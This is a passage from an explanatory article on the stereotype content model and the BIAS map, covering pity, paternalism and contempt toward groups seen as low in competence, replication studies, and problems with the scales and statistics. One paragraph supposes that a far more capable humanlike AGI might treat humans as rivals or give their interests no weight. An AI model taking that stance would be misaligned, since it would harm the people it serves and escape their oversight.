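# Pity, paternalism and contempt toward groups judged low in competence

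## Warmth, competence and the four reactions they predict

Pity, paternalism and contempt are reactions people have to groups they consider less capable than themselves. Pity is sorrow at another's misfortune, felt from a position of superiority. Paternalism means overriding people's choices without their consent, for what one takes to be their own good. Contempt means regarding someone as unworthy of respect, and it usually comes with coldness and exclusion. The stereotype content model (SCM), a theory in social psychology, tries to explain why one low-status group attracts pity while another attracts contempt.

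Common stereotypes in the United States portray both elderly people and drug addicts as low in competence. Yet elderly people mostly meet with sympathy and offers of help, and addicts with disgust and avoidance. This shared stereotype of low competence cannot explain the different reactions.

The closest figures for this comparison come from *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002), which covered drug dealers rather than addicts. American students rated how society views each group on a scale from 1 to 5. Drug dealers scored 2.31 for competence, almost the same as the average of 2.28 for elderly people, disabled people and people with intellectual disabilities. For warmth, dealers scored 1.45, while the other three groups averaged 3.73. The perceived competence of elderly people varies between countries. In a similar survey in Bergen, reported in *Stereotypes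 of Norwegian social groups* (Bye, Herrebrøden and colleagues, 2014), drug addicts were again rated as cold and incompetent, but elderly people scored 3.28 for competence, somewhat above the midpoint.

### Two questions about a group

People judge a group they have to deal with on its warmth, meaning whether it intends them good or ill, and on its competence, meaning whether it can carry out its intentions. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, argue that anyone living among others needs to judge both. A group's ill will matters little if the group cannot act on it, and its ability is reassuring or alarming depending on its intentions. Their warmth scales include friendly, sincere, good-natured and trustworthy, and their competence scales include capable, skilful, intelligent and confident. Warmth here is a trait that people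 ascribe to a group, not a feeling they have toward it.

Other psychologists had found much the same pair under other names, such as communion and agency, or morality and competence. Cuddy and colleagues describe a test in which Abele and Wojciszke had participants rate 300 trait words on several of these dimensions. Two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variation in the ratings. The definition of competence has since changed slightly. The 2008 chapter uses "competence" rather than "agency" because a group can possess a skill without using it, whereas Fiske (2018), in *Stereotype Content*, counts both capability and assertiveness as part of competence.

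Rating a group high or low on each of the two questions gives four combinations, and the model links each one to different emotions. The table gives the model's own examples from 2002, which reflect American stereotypes of that time.

| Stereotype | Perceived place in society | Predicted emotions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but not competent | Low status, not competing | Pity, sympathy | Elderly people, disabled people, housewives |
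| Neither warm nor competent | Low status, competing | Contempt, disgust, anger, resentment | Welfare recipients, poor people |
| Competent but not warm | High status, competing | Envy, jealousy | Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists |
| Warm and competent | High status, not competing | Pride, admiration | One's own group, close allies |

Psychologists often call a group stereotyped as cold and incompetent a "low-low" group. The BIAS map, developed later, extends the stereotype content model's predictions from emotions to how people treat each kind of group.

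### How status and competition shape the two judgements

Fiske and colleagues trace both judgements to a group's perceived place in society. Groups seen as having higher status are judged more competent, because people notice who holds the prestigious jobs and the money and infer that those people must be able. The researchers suggest that people make this inference because they read traits off circumstances and believe that people generally get what they deserve. The inference is a poor guide to real ability, since a group that employers shut out of good jobs will look incompetent whatever its members could do in them. The link between status and judged competence was also not inevitable, since resentful onlookers might have put a successful group's position down to luck or cheating and thought its members stupid.

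People judge a group as less warm when they see it as a competitor. If its gains seem to come from their losses, they suspect its intentions. A group that stays in a subordinate role and doesn't compete is seen as kind and good-natured. Researchers argue that this praise serves the better-off, who give up very little by offering it. It rewards deference and makes an unequal arrangement comfortable for those on top.

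In the model, low-low groups count as competitors even though they are poor and have little power, because the competition is over resources rather than status. Onlookers believe that these groups drain money and political attention from a fixed pool, leaving less for everyone else.

Attitudes toward welfare recipients illustrate how perceived status, competition and blame lead to a predicted emotion. Americans do not associate welfare recipients with prestigious jobs or economic success, so they see them as low in status and judge them incompetent. Many also believe that welfare is paid for at the expense of people like themselves, so they see recipients as competitors and judge them cold. The predicted emotion then depends on blame. This prediction draws on research by the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who found that people pity those whose misfortune was beyond their control and feel anger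 at those who could have avoided theirs. Someone who thinks welfare recipients exploit the system will hold them responsible for their own position, and the predicted emotion is contempt. Elderly people are judged similarly low in status and competence, but few people see them as rivals and they are not to blame for their age, so the predicted emotion is pity.

### The 2002 study

Fiske and colleagues tested these claims on nine American samples. In Massachusetts, 73 students and 38 other adults first rated 23 groups on warmth, competence, status and competition. To avoid the objection that they had chosen groups to suit their theory, the researchers based the next survey on the 25 groups that pilot participants named most often, and 148 students rated half the list each. Five shorter surveys then covered only six groups but included respondents from Colorado to Florida, with average ages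 from about 20 in one sample to 78 in another. The ninth sample, of 55 students, rated emotions.

The questionnaires told participants to rate each group as American society sees it, and added that the researchers had no interest in personal beliefs. This wording was meant to capture the shared stereotype and to get round people's reluctance to admit to prejudice. A student who gave welfare recipients a 2 for warmth was therefore reporting their reputation, and may privately have thought them as kind as anyone else. The researchers concede that the items on competition made this distinction less clear, because they asked about resources lost to "people like me". Still, when the researchers compared the answers of white women, white men and members of minorities, only 8% of 280 comparisons showed a difference. That fits the idea that participants were all describing the same public image,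 though it leaves open how many of them believed in it.

The researchers averaged the ratings and plotted each group as a point, with competence on one axis and warmth on the other. They then used two statistical procedures to sort the points into clusters. The first started with each group on its own and merged the most similar ones step by step. The researchers took the number of clusters that remained just before clearly dissimilar ones were merged, a choice that is partly a matter of judgement. The second procedure assigned each group to one of that number of clusters. In the first two samples, 16 of the 23 groups clustered reliably. Disabled people were among the exceptions. The students' ratings placed them in the pitied cluster with elderly people, while the other adults' ratings placed them in the despised cluster with welfare recipients and the poor.

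In the survey of 148 students, the groups formed five clusters. Elderly people, disabled people and people with intellectual disabilities were rated warm but incompetent. Poor people, welfare recipients and homeless people were rated low on both dimensions, averaging 1.97 for competence and 2.42 for warmth on a five-point scale. These two clusters did not differ statistically in competence, but the first scored 1.3 points higher for warmth. This comparison is better evidence for the contrast between pitied and despised groups than the ratings of drug dealers, because the researchers removed drug dealers from the cluster analysis as an outlier. Rich people, professionals, Asians and Jews were among the groups rated competent but cold, while Christians, students, women, white people and the middle class scored high on both dimensions.

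The fifth cluster fell in the middle of the plane and fitted none of the four combinations. It included Black people, gay men, Muslims and blue-collar workers. A middling score may mean that a group has no clear stereotype, or it may be the average of two opposite ones. The second explanation has some support for Black people. The earlier survey asked separately about Black professionals, who fell in the competent but cold cluster, and poor Black people, who fell in the cluster low in both warmth and competence.

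Groups rated higher in status were also rated more competent. The correlation across groups was .97 or .98 in every survey, where 1 would be an exact match. A correlation this high could mean that the questionnaire measured one thing twice. The researchers reply that a prestigious job is not the same thing as skill. In the survey of 148 students, they also dropped an item on education because it was too similar to intelligence, and the correlation stayed at .98.

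The link between competition and warmth was weaker. Across groups the correlations ran from −.53 to −.69, so groups that seemed more competitive also seemed colder, but the average correlation within individual respondents' answers was only −.11 to −.36. In Norway, Bye and colleagues found a correlation of only −.28 across 25 groups, which was not statistically significant. This matters because the model uses competition to explain why one incompetent group seems warm and another cold. In *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception*, Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt added symbolic threat, the sense that a group endangers one's values, to the material competition measured in earlier surveys. Together the two kinds of threat predicted warmth better.

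These correlations cannot show what causes what. A group's real or imagined traits might determine its place in society, and the 2002 paper allows for that possibility. Cuddy and colleagues report the same relations for groups that experimenters invented. This is stronger evidence, because an experimenter can decide in advance how much status an invented group has and whether it competes.

### Mixed stereotypes and the idea of prejudice as dislike

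Since Gordon Allport's book *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), social psychologists had usually treated prejudice as a general antipathy, in which people think badly of an out-group (a group they do not belong to) in most respects at once. If prejudice were only that, the points on the plane would lie along a single line from groups people like and respect to groups they neither like nor respect, and praise for an out-group would indicate less prejudice.

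In the first student sample, 13 of the 23 groups fell into one of the two mixed clusters, either warm but incompetent or competent but cold. In the sample of other adults, 11 did. For the survey of 148 students, pilot participants were asked to name groups of very low status, which made pure antipathy more likely to appear. Even there, nine of the 24 groups fell into a mixed cluster and only three into the cluster low on both. These cluster counts are fairer than a count of every group whose warmth and competence scores reliably differed. That looser count gives 19 of 24, but it includes welfare recipients and homeless people, whom respondents rated low on both, with warmth only slightly higher.

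Fiske and colleagues also dispute that the flattering half of a mixed stereotype softens the other half. An anti-Semite who calls Jews extraordinarily clever is explaining why he thinks they are dangerous. Seeing elderly people or housewives as sweet but incapable instead gives people a reason to like them and a reason to keep them out of positions of responsibility, without any sense of contradiction. On this view, pity is a form of prejudice, even though the person who feels it may mean well.

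The emotion ratings fit most of the model, except for the groups rated low in both warmth and competence. The 55 students, 50 of them women, rated how much each group made their own group feel each of 24 emotions, again as society sees it. For the warm but incompetent cluster, pity averaged 3.66 and contempt 1.70, as the model predicts. The low-low cluster drew more contempt than any other, at 2.50, but it drew even more pity, at 3.39. The researchers had not expected this, though they call it unsurprising in hindsight. Students reported nearly as much pity for this cluster as for the warm but incompetent one, but more contempt and less admiration (1.36 against 2.29). The sample was small and nearly all women, and the students were reporting society's feelings rather than their own, so the study is weak evidence for any exact ratio of pity to contempt.

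Fiske and her colleagues have used both "contempt" and "disgust" for the model's hostile emotion. They wrote of contempt in 2002, but the abstract of their 2008 chapter lists disgust instead, and a section title in the same chapter uses contempt again. Fiske also speaks of disgust toward homeless people in the Association for Psychological Science's *War and Peace and Stereotypes*. The 2002 ratings cannot be used to tell which word fits better, because the contempt scale combined "contemptuous" and "disgusted" with six other items, including "angry", "hateful" and "uneasy", and a high score could reflect any of these.

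In all this research, humans judge other humans. With a humanlike AGI, an AI would be judging humans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. It is humanlike in the sense used here if its motives include social drives copied from human ones or modelled on them, such as concern for others or a wish for their approval. If such a system became far more capable than any person, humans would be the less competent group. If the stereotype content model applied to such a mind, its reaction would depend largely on whether humans seemed well-meaning and harmless or looked like rivals for something it wanted. It might also feel nothing in particular about humans and give their interests no weight. Such indifference does not fit any of the model's four combinations of warmth and competence.

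## From stereotype to treatment, and how well the predictions hold

In *The BIAS Map*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) use a group's perceived warmth and competence to predict whether other people will help it, attack it, work with it or ignore it. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes".

### How a stereotype is supposed to lead to an action

The map classifies treatment by whether it benefits the group (facilitation) or damages it (harm), and by how much directed effort goes into it. Active treatment, such as defending a group or harassing it, is overt and deliberate. Passive treatment takes less effort and may not look like a decision, but Cuddy and colleagues still count it as consequential in their 2008 chapter. An employer who never gets round to hiring members of a group harms them passively, as does someone who fails to warn them of a danger. Passive facilitation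 can be just as half-hearted, as when a prejudiced customer uses a shop because it is convenient, even though he dislikes its owners.

Perceived warmth determines active treatment. People most urgently need to know a group's intentions toward them, so they make an effort to help groups that seem to mean well and to attack groups that seem hostile. Perceived competence is less urgent and determines passive treatment. People associate with a group they see as capable because it is useful to them, even if they distrust it, and they leave alone a group they see as incapable.

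These rules predict that people will neglect both kinds of group judged low in competence, but will actively help those they see as warm and harass those they see as cold. Elderly people, who are seen as warm but incompetent, would therefore receive help and protection as well as neglect. For example, a family might pay for a grandfather's care but hardly ever visit him. Homeless people, who are seen as neither warm nor competent, would face both harassment and neglect.

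Stereotypes are supposed to affect treatment by arousing emotions that move people to act. Each kind of treatment is linked to two of the four combinations of warmth and competence, so two emotions should lead to it. Admiration and pity should lead to help, contempt and envy to attack, admiration and envy to association, and contempt and pity to neglect. Pity should therefore lead people both to help a group and to neglect it, even though one benefits the group and the other harms it.

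### The 2007 studies

Cuddy and colleagues tested the map in two surveys with a total of 616 respondents, including a representative American sample, and in two experiments with 350 participants. Survey respondents reported how people in America generally behave toward each group, following the 2002 practice of asking for society's view.

The results matched the predictions for all four combinations. Groups seen as warm and incompetent received active help and passive harm, and groups seen as cold and incompetent received both kinds of harm. Emotions predicted treatment more strongly than stereotypes did. They also usually mediated the link between stereotype and treatment, meaning that the stereotype predicted the emotion, the emotion predicted the treatment, and this route statistically accounted for at least part of the link. Groups seen as colder also drew more anger and fear, two emotions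 outside the map, and both were associated with more active harm.

These studies measured what psychologists call behavioural tendencies, which are ratings of how likely people are to help, attack or exclude a group, and did not observe actual behaviour. A respondent who says that Americans harass homeless people may have seen it happen, or he may be inferring it from the stereotype he has just described. Such inferences would make the map look more accurate than it is.

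The step from stereotype to emotion also failed for contempt toward low-competence groups. In an experiment that Cuddy and colleagues review in their 2008 chapter, participants read about an invented immigrant group that had high or low status and did or did not compete with the existing population. They then predicted how people would feel when the immigrants arrived. Admiration, envy and pity went to the expected groups. Low-status competitors should have drawn the most contempt, but they drew less than both high-status competitors and low-status groups that did not compete.

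The researchers suggest that participants were reluctant to report strong negative feelings, since ratings of contempt and disgust stayed near the middle of the scale. They also point to surveys of real groups in which contempt did appear where the model predicts it. However, they slightly oversimplify those surveys when they write that groups low on both dimensions evoke "contempt, but little pity". The students in the 2002 study reported more pity than contempt for these groups.

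### Replications in Norway, Slovakia and Germany

Few researchers had tested whether stereotypes affect treatment through emotions, and none had repeated the original survey to do so until a Norwegian team ran it with 244 participants. Their report, *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, supports the general sequence from stereotype through emotion to treatment. For each of the four kinds of treatment, though, only one emotion mediated the effect, while the map predicts two. So in that sample, low competence did not lead to neglect through both contempt and pity, and warmth did not lead to help through both admiration and pity.

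A larger survey experiment in Slovakia gives more detail on which emotions link stereotypes to treatment. In *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, Findor, Lášticová and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,269 ethnic Slovaks to rate either the Roma, a heavily stigmatised minority, or the country's Hungarians, who have much higher status. Half gave their own view and half gave the view of most people in Slovakia, making four conditions.

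Pity linked warmth to help in every condition, and admiration did so in three. Contempt linked coldness to attack in three conditions, while envy never did. Contempt was also the main emotion linking stereotypes to neglect. The researchers single out pity as the link to neglect only where participants gave society's view of the Roma. The evidence that pity leads to help, as the map predicts, was therefore much more consistent than the evidence that it leads to neglect.

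Findor and colleagues caution that mediation analyses of this kind assume that stereotypes come before emotions and emotions before treatment, although other orders could produce the same correlations. *The 'Conceptual Distance Effect' in the Causal Effects Under Experimental Manipulation*, an experiment from 2026, shows that liking or disliking a group can shape stereotypes about it. The experimenters first induced participants to like or dislike imaginary groups, then asked them what the groups were like. On a five-point scale, participants rated the warmth of the groups they had learned to like at 4.15 and that of the groups they had learned to dislike at 2.50. Similarly, someone may call addicts cold because they already despise them.

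The German study is the hardest to reconcile with the map. In *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany*, Froehlich and Schulte (2019) asked 200 people, most of them students at a distance-learning university, how Germans in general see and treat 17 immigrant groups. Each person rated five. Before collecting data, they registered a model in which warmth predicted only active treatment and competence predicted only passive treatment.

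Every link in that model was statistically significant, but the model as a whole fitted badly. It scored .49 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want .90 or more. The researchers then added links from warmth to passive treatment and from competence to active treatment, along with some other changes, and the index rose to .97. The table gives the strength of each link in the revised model. A value of .34 means that when warmth rises by one standard deviation, the rating of help rises by about a third of a standard deviation.

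| Treatment, with the wording used | Link with warmth | Link with competence | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active facilitation (help, protect) | .34 | .19 | 21% |
| Active harm (fight, attack) | −.12 | −.18 | 7% |
| Passive facilitation (cooperate, associate) | .25 | .33 | 26% |
| Passive harm (exclude, demean) | −.17 | −.22 | 11% |

If the map were strictly right, the links with warmth would be large in the first two rows and near zero in the others, with the reverse pattern for competence. Only help comes close to this pattern, with warmth a reliably stronger predictor than competence, though not by much (p = .044). For the other three kinds of treatment, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two predictors. The links with harm were also small, and warmth and competence together accounted for only 7% of the variation in attack.

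This evidence is limited. The revised model fits well partly because the researchers adjusted it to the same data. They recruited fewer than the 300 participants they had planned. They did not measure emotions, so the study did not test that part of the map. They also suggest that the German immigration debate had mixed up worries about status, money and culture, which would make all the ratings correlate. None of the 17 groups had as extreme a reputation as homeless people in the United States. The least favoured cluster, which included Syrians, Afghans and Romanians, averaged 2.70 for warmth and 2.44 for competence on a five-point scale.

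Froehlich and Schulte also draw on work by Becker and Asbrock about groups with mixed stereotypes, which include pitied groups. People lean toward helping such a group when they are thinking of its warmth and toward neglecting it when they are thinking of its incompetence. This makes it more plausible that elderly people receive both help and neglect, as the map predicts, because the two reactions need not occur at the same moment. It also makes the prediction harder to use, since one has to know which trait people will be thinking about.

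### Society's view and the respondent's own

The original researchers asked respondents for society's view of a group. Many later researchers asked for respondents' own views instead, often without treating the change as important, though the Slovak experiment shows that it is.

For warmth and competence, it made far more difference which group participants rated than whose view they gave. The test statistics were 374 for the group and 18 for the wording. For treatment the order reversed, with 310 for the group and 1,754 for the wording. Participants said that most Slovaks would attack and exclude the Roma much more than they would themselves. (The comparison is approximate, because Findor and colleagues found that the scales did not work identically in all four conditions.)

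One explanation is that people hide their own hostility. Another is that they overestimate everyone else's, an often documented error that psychologists call conservative bias. Asking for personal views may therefore understate how badly people treat a despised group, and asking for society's view may exaggerate it.

This problem may explain why results from studies of refugees in Germany conflict. In some studies, refugees were seen as fairly cold and incompetent. In others, from much the same years, they were seen as moderately to very warm and moderately competent, and respondents reported little contempt and a good deal of pity. Bye (2020), in *Intergroup Relations During the Refugee Crisis*, points out that respondents in the studies with harsher results were asked for society's view, while those in the others were asked for their own.

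Bye then compared the two kinds of question in a Norwegian survey of 1,062 people in March 2016, shortly after large numbers of refugees had arrived in Europe. Respondents again described society as colder toward asylum seekers than they were themselves. Those asked about their own feelings reported more admiration and sympathy than other respondents attributed to Norwegians in general.

The survey is especially useful because 228 of the respondents lived near a newly opened reception centre and reported what they had done, such as volunteering, bringing gifts or joining protests. These are still self-reports, but they come closer to conduct than ratings of what Americans or Germans tend to do. People's own stereotypes and emotions correlated with both helping and harming. Those who thought that other people held harsher stereotypes or felt more anger and fear also reported more harmful behaviour,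 but these beliefs were much less connected with helping. The correlations cannot show whether a hostile climate encourages people to act or whether hostile people assume that everyone agrees with them.

### Whether the scales measure two separate things

All of this research assumes that warmth and competence scores measure what they are meant to measure. Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) checked that assumption against published data in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*. They preregistered their plan and obtained 78 datasets from English-speaking samples (20,819 participants) and 29 from German samples (10,854 participants).

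They mainly used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which questions measure warmth and which measure competence, then tests whether people's answers fit that pattern. If these two traits explain the answers, the answers to different questions should correlate only as much as the traits imply.

The questions within each scale were consistent enough, with an average reliability of .84 for warmth and .83 for competence in the English data. But the two-trait pattern fitted in only about 35% of 1,093 tests. Friehs and colleagues then tested whether the scales worked the same way for different groups, which is necessary for comparing the groups' average scores. People might call an elderly woman "capable" for managing her own shopping but hold a surgeon to a different standard, so the same score would mean different things. The scales worked the same way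 in about 11% of cases.

That result is serious because the field mostly compares averages, such as the warmth ratings in the 2002 survey, which differed widely between pitied and despised groups. A gap that large may well survive better measurement, but without comparable scales nobody can say how much of it would. The BIAS map also requires scales with the same units for each group, because without them a researcher can't claim that warmth predicts help more strongly for one group than for another.

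Tests of the two-trait model sometimes fail because there are more than two traits, not because warmth and competence are really one. A study by Stanciu, included in Friehs and colleagues' overview of such tests, compared two versions of the model for 25 groups. The usual two-trait version fitted one group, while a four-trait version, which split warmth into trustworthiness and friendliness and competence into efficacy and conscientiousness, fitted 13. Tests also fail because of poor questionnaires. Critics have faulted the original scales for their small and uniform samples and for an unclear choice of questions, and later researchers added and dropped items as they liked.

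Better-designed scales seem to help. Friehs's (2021) dissertation, *On the Structural Validity, Measurement and Advanced Statistical Modelling*, includes a study of refugees in which the usual kind of scale failed for six of 16 groups. In a further study, she and her colleagues built new scales for stereotypes about occupations, testing the questions as they went, and these scales performed well. Scales designed for occupations may not work for groups such as addicts or people with dementia, but the result suggests that at least some of the problem comes from the questions rather than the underlying idea.

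### The ABC model and the joint paper of 2021

A different objection is that researchers found warmth and competence because they asked about them. Alex Koch, Roland Imhoff and colleagues tried to avoid this in the work behind their 2016 ABC model (agency, beliefs and communion). They had participants judge how similar groups were, for example by placing similar groups close together on a screen, instead of giving them a list of traits. They then worked out which dimensions best reproduced these judgments.

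The two dimensions that stood out were agency, which covers status, wealth and power and overlaps heavily with competence, and beliefs, which run from conservative to progressive. Communion, the counterpart of warmth, did not appear as a separate dimension. Groups near the middle on both dimensions tended to seem communal, and groups at the extremes did not.

The findings conflict over the groups people pity. If communion is highest for groups in the middle of the agency scale, groups at the very bottom should seldom seem warm, but the combination of warm and incompetent was common in the 2002 data. Some of the conflict comes from the method. People sorting dozens of groups by similarity may not be thinking about whether each group means well, but that is hard to ignore when deciding whether to trust someone.

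Koch and his former opponents later worked on the conflict together and found that people largely agree about which groups are powerful and which are progressive. They agree less about which groups are warm, because they tend to see warmth in groups that resemble themselves. Averaging across people therefore hides more disagreement about warmth than about status. This complicates predictions for low-competence groups, because their perceived warmth is supposed to determine whether they meet pity or contempt. If people disagree about warmth, one person may pity the same welfare recipient whom another despises, and no single point on the plane will describe both reactions.

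In 2021 Andrea Abele, Naomi Ellemers, Fiske, Koch and Vincent Yzerbyt, who had each developed a competing theory, jointly published *Navigating the Social World*. They agreed on two basic dimensions. The vertical dimension concerns getting ahead and covers competence and agency, which divide into ability and assertiveness. The horizontal dimension concerns getting along and covers warmth and communion, which divide into friendliness and morality. This kept the two dimensions of the stereotype content model, but they also accepted part of Koch's argument by adding beliefs as a third dimension that matters in some settings.

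They did not settle which dimension comes first or how the two relate to each other. People process the horizontal dimension faster and give it more weight, but the vertical one can be more informative, depending on the task and on how many groups people are judging. These open questions affect the BIAS map, which gives warmth the leading role on the ground that intentions matter most.

Later and related work supports both additions. *A matter of trust* (Cuadrado, 2020) gives some support to treating morality as a distinct part of warmth. In its three studies of relations between Spaniards and Moroccans, groups that seemed more moral aroused more positive emotions and, through them, more willingness to help and cooperate. This held when Spanish adolescents judged Moroccan immigrants, when Moroccans judged Spaniards, and in an experiment. *Registered report* (Thompson, Cassario and colleagues,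 2025) supports the addition of beliefs. It describes earlier models of why liberals and conservatives are prejudiced against different groups. Models that used only a group's perceived ideology predicted these prejudices better than models that used its status.

The model is also compatible with an older pair of dimensions, evaluation (good or bad) and potency (strong or weak). In three studies, Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt found that these run diagonally across the plane formed by warmth and competence. Pitied groups lie at the weak end of the potency diagonal, and groups low in both warmth and competence lie at the bad end of the evaluation diagonal.

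### Which predictions hold up

The prediction with the best support is that people help groups they see as warm. The American, Slovak and German data all support it, and in the German study helping was the only outcome that warmth clearly predicted better than competence did. There is also good support for the idea that emotions lie somewhere between stereotypes and treatment, but that support does not extend to pairing each kind of treatment with two particular emotions or to a fixed causal order.

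There is much less evidence that warmth determines active treatment and competence determines passive treatment. When Bye analysed how 13 kinds of behaviour near the reception centres went together, they fell into two sets, helpful and harmful, rather than four. Avoiding the asylum seekers, which counts as passive on the map, went with organising protests against them. This is a limited test, because only a couple of the 13 were clearly passive. But the standard questionnaires have a related weakness, since they measure passive harm with the words "exclude" and "demean", and demeaning someone is quite different from forgetting about them.

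There is little evidence that pity itself leads people to neglect a group. Groups judged low in competence do have worse scores on passive harm, but those scores may reflect insult and exclusion more than inattention. For groups seen as cold and incompetent, the results go in the predicted direction of attack, but the effects are small and the measure is poor. In the Slovak condition that asked for society's view of the Roma, "fight" and "attack" had a reliability of only .22, so they barely measured a common tendency. The Roma were the most stigmatised group in the experiment, so a good measure of active harm was most needed for them.

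## Pity and how it differs from compassion

A person who pities someone feels both concerned for them and superior to them, and usually believes that they did not cause their misfortune. Compassion is concern at another's suffering and a wish to relieve it, and it does not require feeling superior to the sufferer. The stereotype content model lists pity and sympathy as one predicted reaction, so surveys based on it do little to distinguish pity from compassion.

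The sense of superiority in pity involves seeing someone as a lesser person, not just being better off than they are. Consider a woman whose husband has died, through no fault of hers in anyone's eyes. Her friends are sorry for her and are better off because their own husbands are alive, but people would not normally say that everyone who comforts her pities her. A friend would begin to pity her by seeing her as a lesser person, for example by assuming that, as a widow, she can't manage her own money.

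Someone whose rival falls ill may not feel the concern that pity requires. Suppose a shopkeeper's main competitor develops cancer through no fault of his own, which gives the shopkeeper an advantage. If the shopkeeper feels only relief, he does not pity his competitor. If he feels concern, it may be because the illness has removed the threat, which would fit the model's claim that people see others as warmer when they are not competing. The sick man may prefer the old hostility, since the shopkeeper at least took him seriously when he feared him.

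Strangers may pity a blind man who is content with his life, even though he doesn't think anything bad has happened to him. Pity therefore requires only that the onlooker believes there is a misfortune, and the onlooker can be wrong. Compassion can rest on the same mistake, but the blind man can correct it by explaining that he isn't suffering. Pity is harder to correct because an onlooker who is comparing the man's condition with his own may decide that the man is only pretending to be content.

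The belief that the person is blameless is the least essential part of pity. It makes pity stronger and more likely, but people can also pity those they blame. Many Americans hold welfare recipients responsible for their own poverty, yet the students in the 2002 survey reported a good deal of pity for the cluster of groups that included welfare recipients. People sometimes pity a gambler who has ruined himself.

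### Control over the misfortune

Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, proposed that emotional reactions to success and failure depend on whether the perceived cause lies in the person or outside (locus), whether it lasts (stability), and whether anyone could have controlled it (controllability).

Weiner, Perry and Magnusson (1988) applied this theory to ten stigmas, which are conditions or kinds of conduct that mark people out for disapproval or avoidance. They included blindness, Alzheimer's disease, obesity and child abuse. In the first experiment, participants judged that people with physically based stigmas had no control over how their condition began, and reported pity for them, no anger, and a willingness to help. They thought people with mental or behavioural stigmas could have prevented them, and reported little pity for these people,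 much anger and a tendency to withhold help. In preparation for a study with *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire*, people rated Weiner's categories for control. They rated child abusers and obese people highest, and people with Alzheimer's disease and blind people lowest.

Participants in the 1988 study also saw the physical conditions as mostly irreversible and the others as mostly reversible. This means they felt most pity for people whose conditions they expected to last. Because the two judgements went together, the first experiment could not show which of them produced the pity.

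The second experiment is better evidence about control, because the researchers changed what participants believed about the cause. Feelings and willingness to help changed with the belief, although the researchers could not shift beliefs equally for every stigma. *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) gives examples from later research. People feel more pity for someone who caught AIDS from a blood transfusion than for someone who caught it through drug use. They also pity someone made poor by a natural disaster more than someone who gambled his money away, and someone with inherited obesity more than someone who became obese by overeating.

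The 1988 results have held up well. Yeung (2022), in *Attributional analysis of reactions to stigmas*, reported a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 804 American online participants, which Yeung and Feldman later published as a journal article. The type of stigma, physical or mental-behavioural, had large effects on sympathy, anger and willingness to help. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in a rating that one factor explains once the others are set aside, was at least .35 for each of these effects. Greater perceived control also reduced sympathy and the tendency to donate or assist, and increased blame and anger, but some of these effects were as small as .03. A new explanation of how a condition began may therefore change people's reactions to it only a little.

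Beliefs about control also differ between people. In *The Relative Understanding of Stigma About Health (RUSH) Study*, respondents who thought a condition was more controllable reported more stigma toward it, and this held for every condition surveyed. The link was especially strong for Alzheimer's disease, which most people regard as uncontrollable. The survey measured stigma, not pity, but it suggests that some people will not feel pity even for a condition that usually attracts it.

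None of this research separates pity from compassion. Yeung and Feldman use "pity" to describe the original findings and "sympathy" to describe their own, but neither word shows whether participants felt superior to the people they rated. Participants also reported only what they would be willing to do for a described person, and it is easier to say this than to do it.

### The experiment with the forgetful plumber

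Cuddy, Norton and Fiske studied what happens when an older person fits the stereotype of incompetence or departs from it. They gave 55 Princeton undergraduates a short description of George, a 71-year-old retired plumber who plays golf, enjoys long walks with his wife and sees a lot of his grandchildren. One group read only this. A second group also read that George had begun to have memory problems, and that his wife had to remind him where his keys were after he spent half an hour looking for them. A third group also read that George prided himself on his perfect memory and eventually remembered where he had left his keys without help.

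The students then rated George from 1 to 9 on several traits. The researchers averaged the ratings for "warm", "friendly" and "good-natured" into a warmth score.

| Version of George | Average warmth (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Forgetful | 7.47 |
| Good memory | 6.85 |
| No information about memory | 6.59 |

The forgetful George was rated warmest, while ratings of his competence did not differ reliably between the three versions. Cuddy and colleagues concluded that older people who confirm the stereotype of incompetence are seen as warmer, and lose nothing because people already thought them incapable. Older people who show ability get no credit for it. If this is right, the stereotype gives older people a reason to play the sweet, helpless grandparent, which confirms what observers expect. The researchers suggest that observers like such a person partly because he makes the world seem predictable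 and the social order seem fair.

But the statistics in the article were wrong. The researchers had reported highly significant differences between the forgetful George and each of the others, with t values of 5.03 and 11.14. In a blog post, *Old stereotypes* (2016), Nick Brown recalculated them from the published averages and got 1.80 and 3.29. Cuddy, Norton and Fiske (2016) then published a corrigendum with almost the same values. The forgetful George was still rated significantly warmer than the George without memory information, but the difference between him and the George with a good memory was only marginally significant (p = .08). The researchers maintain that the correction leaves their conclusions unchanged. Brown had already called that claim bizarre when he heard a correction was coming.

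Brown also showed that two of the averages are impossible for the group sizes the article implies. Each student's warmth score was the average of three whole-number ratings, so the average for 18 students must be a whole number divided by 54. With 18 students in the forgetful group, the reported average of 7.47 is impossible, and the nearest possible values are 7.46 and 7.48. The average of 6.85 is impossible for the same reason. Both averages become possible if the forgetful group had 19 students and the good-memory group had 18, so this may only be a reporting error. The corrigendum does not explain it.

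Even if its figures were correct, the experiment would support a weaker conclusion than the researchers drew. If seeming competent made older people seem less warm, the George with the good memory should have seemed the coldest of the three. He scored slightly higher than the George whose memory wasn't mentioned, a difference well within chance. The remaining finding is that students liked a forgetful man better than one whose memory they knew nothing about. The experiment also had no young George, so it can't show that people reward forgetfulness particularly in the old. Forgetfulness may make people of any age more likeable.

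The competence result is also ambiguous. The stereotype may have been too firm for evidence of a good memory to change it, or a story about lost keys may be too weak as evidence of competence. Cuddy and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which a clearer description of competence also made no difference, which slightly favours the first explanation.

There is better evidence that the stereotype is widespread. In the same article, students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea rated elderly people on a five-point scale, giving them an average of 3.49 for warmth and 2.53 for competence. The gap was just as wide in the three East Asian samples, where the tradition of respect for elders might have narrowed it.

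### Why pitied people get help and still miss out

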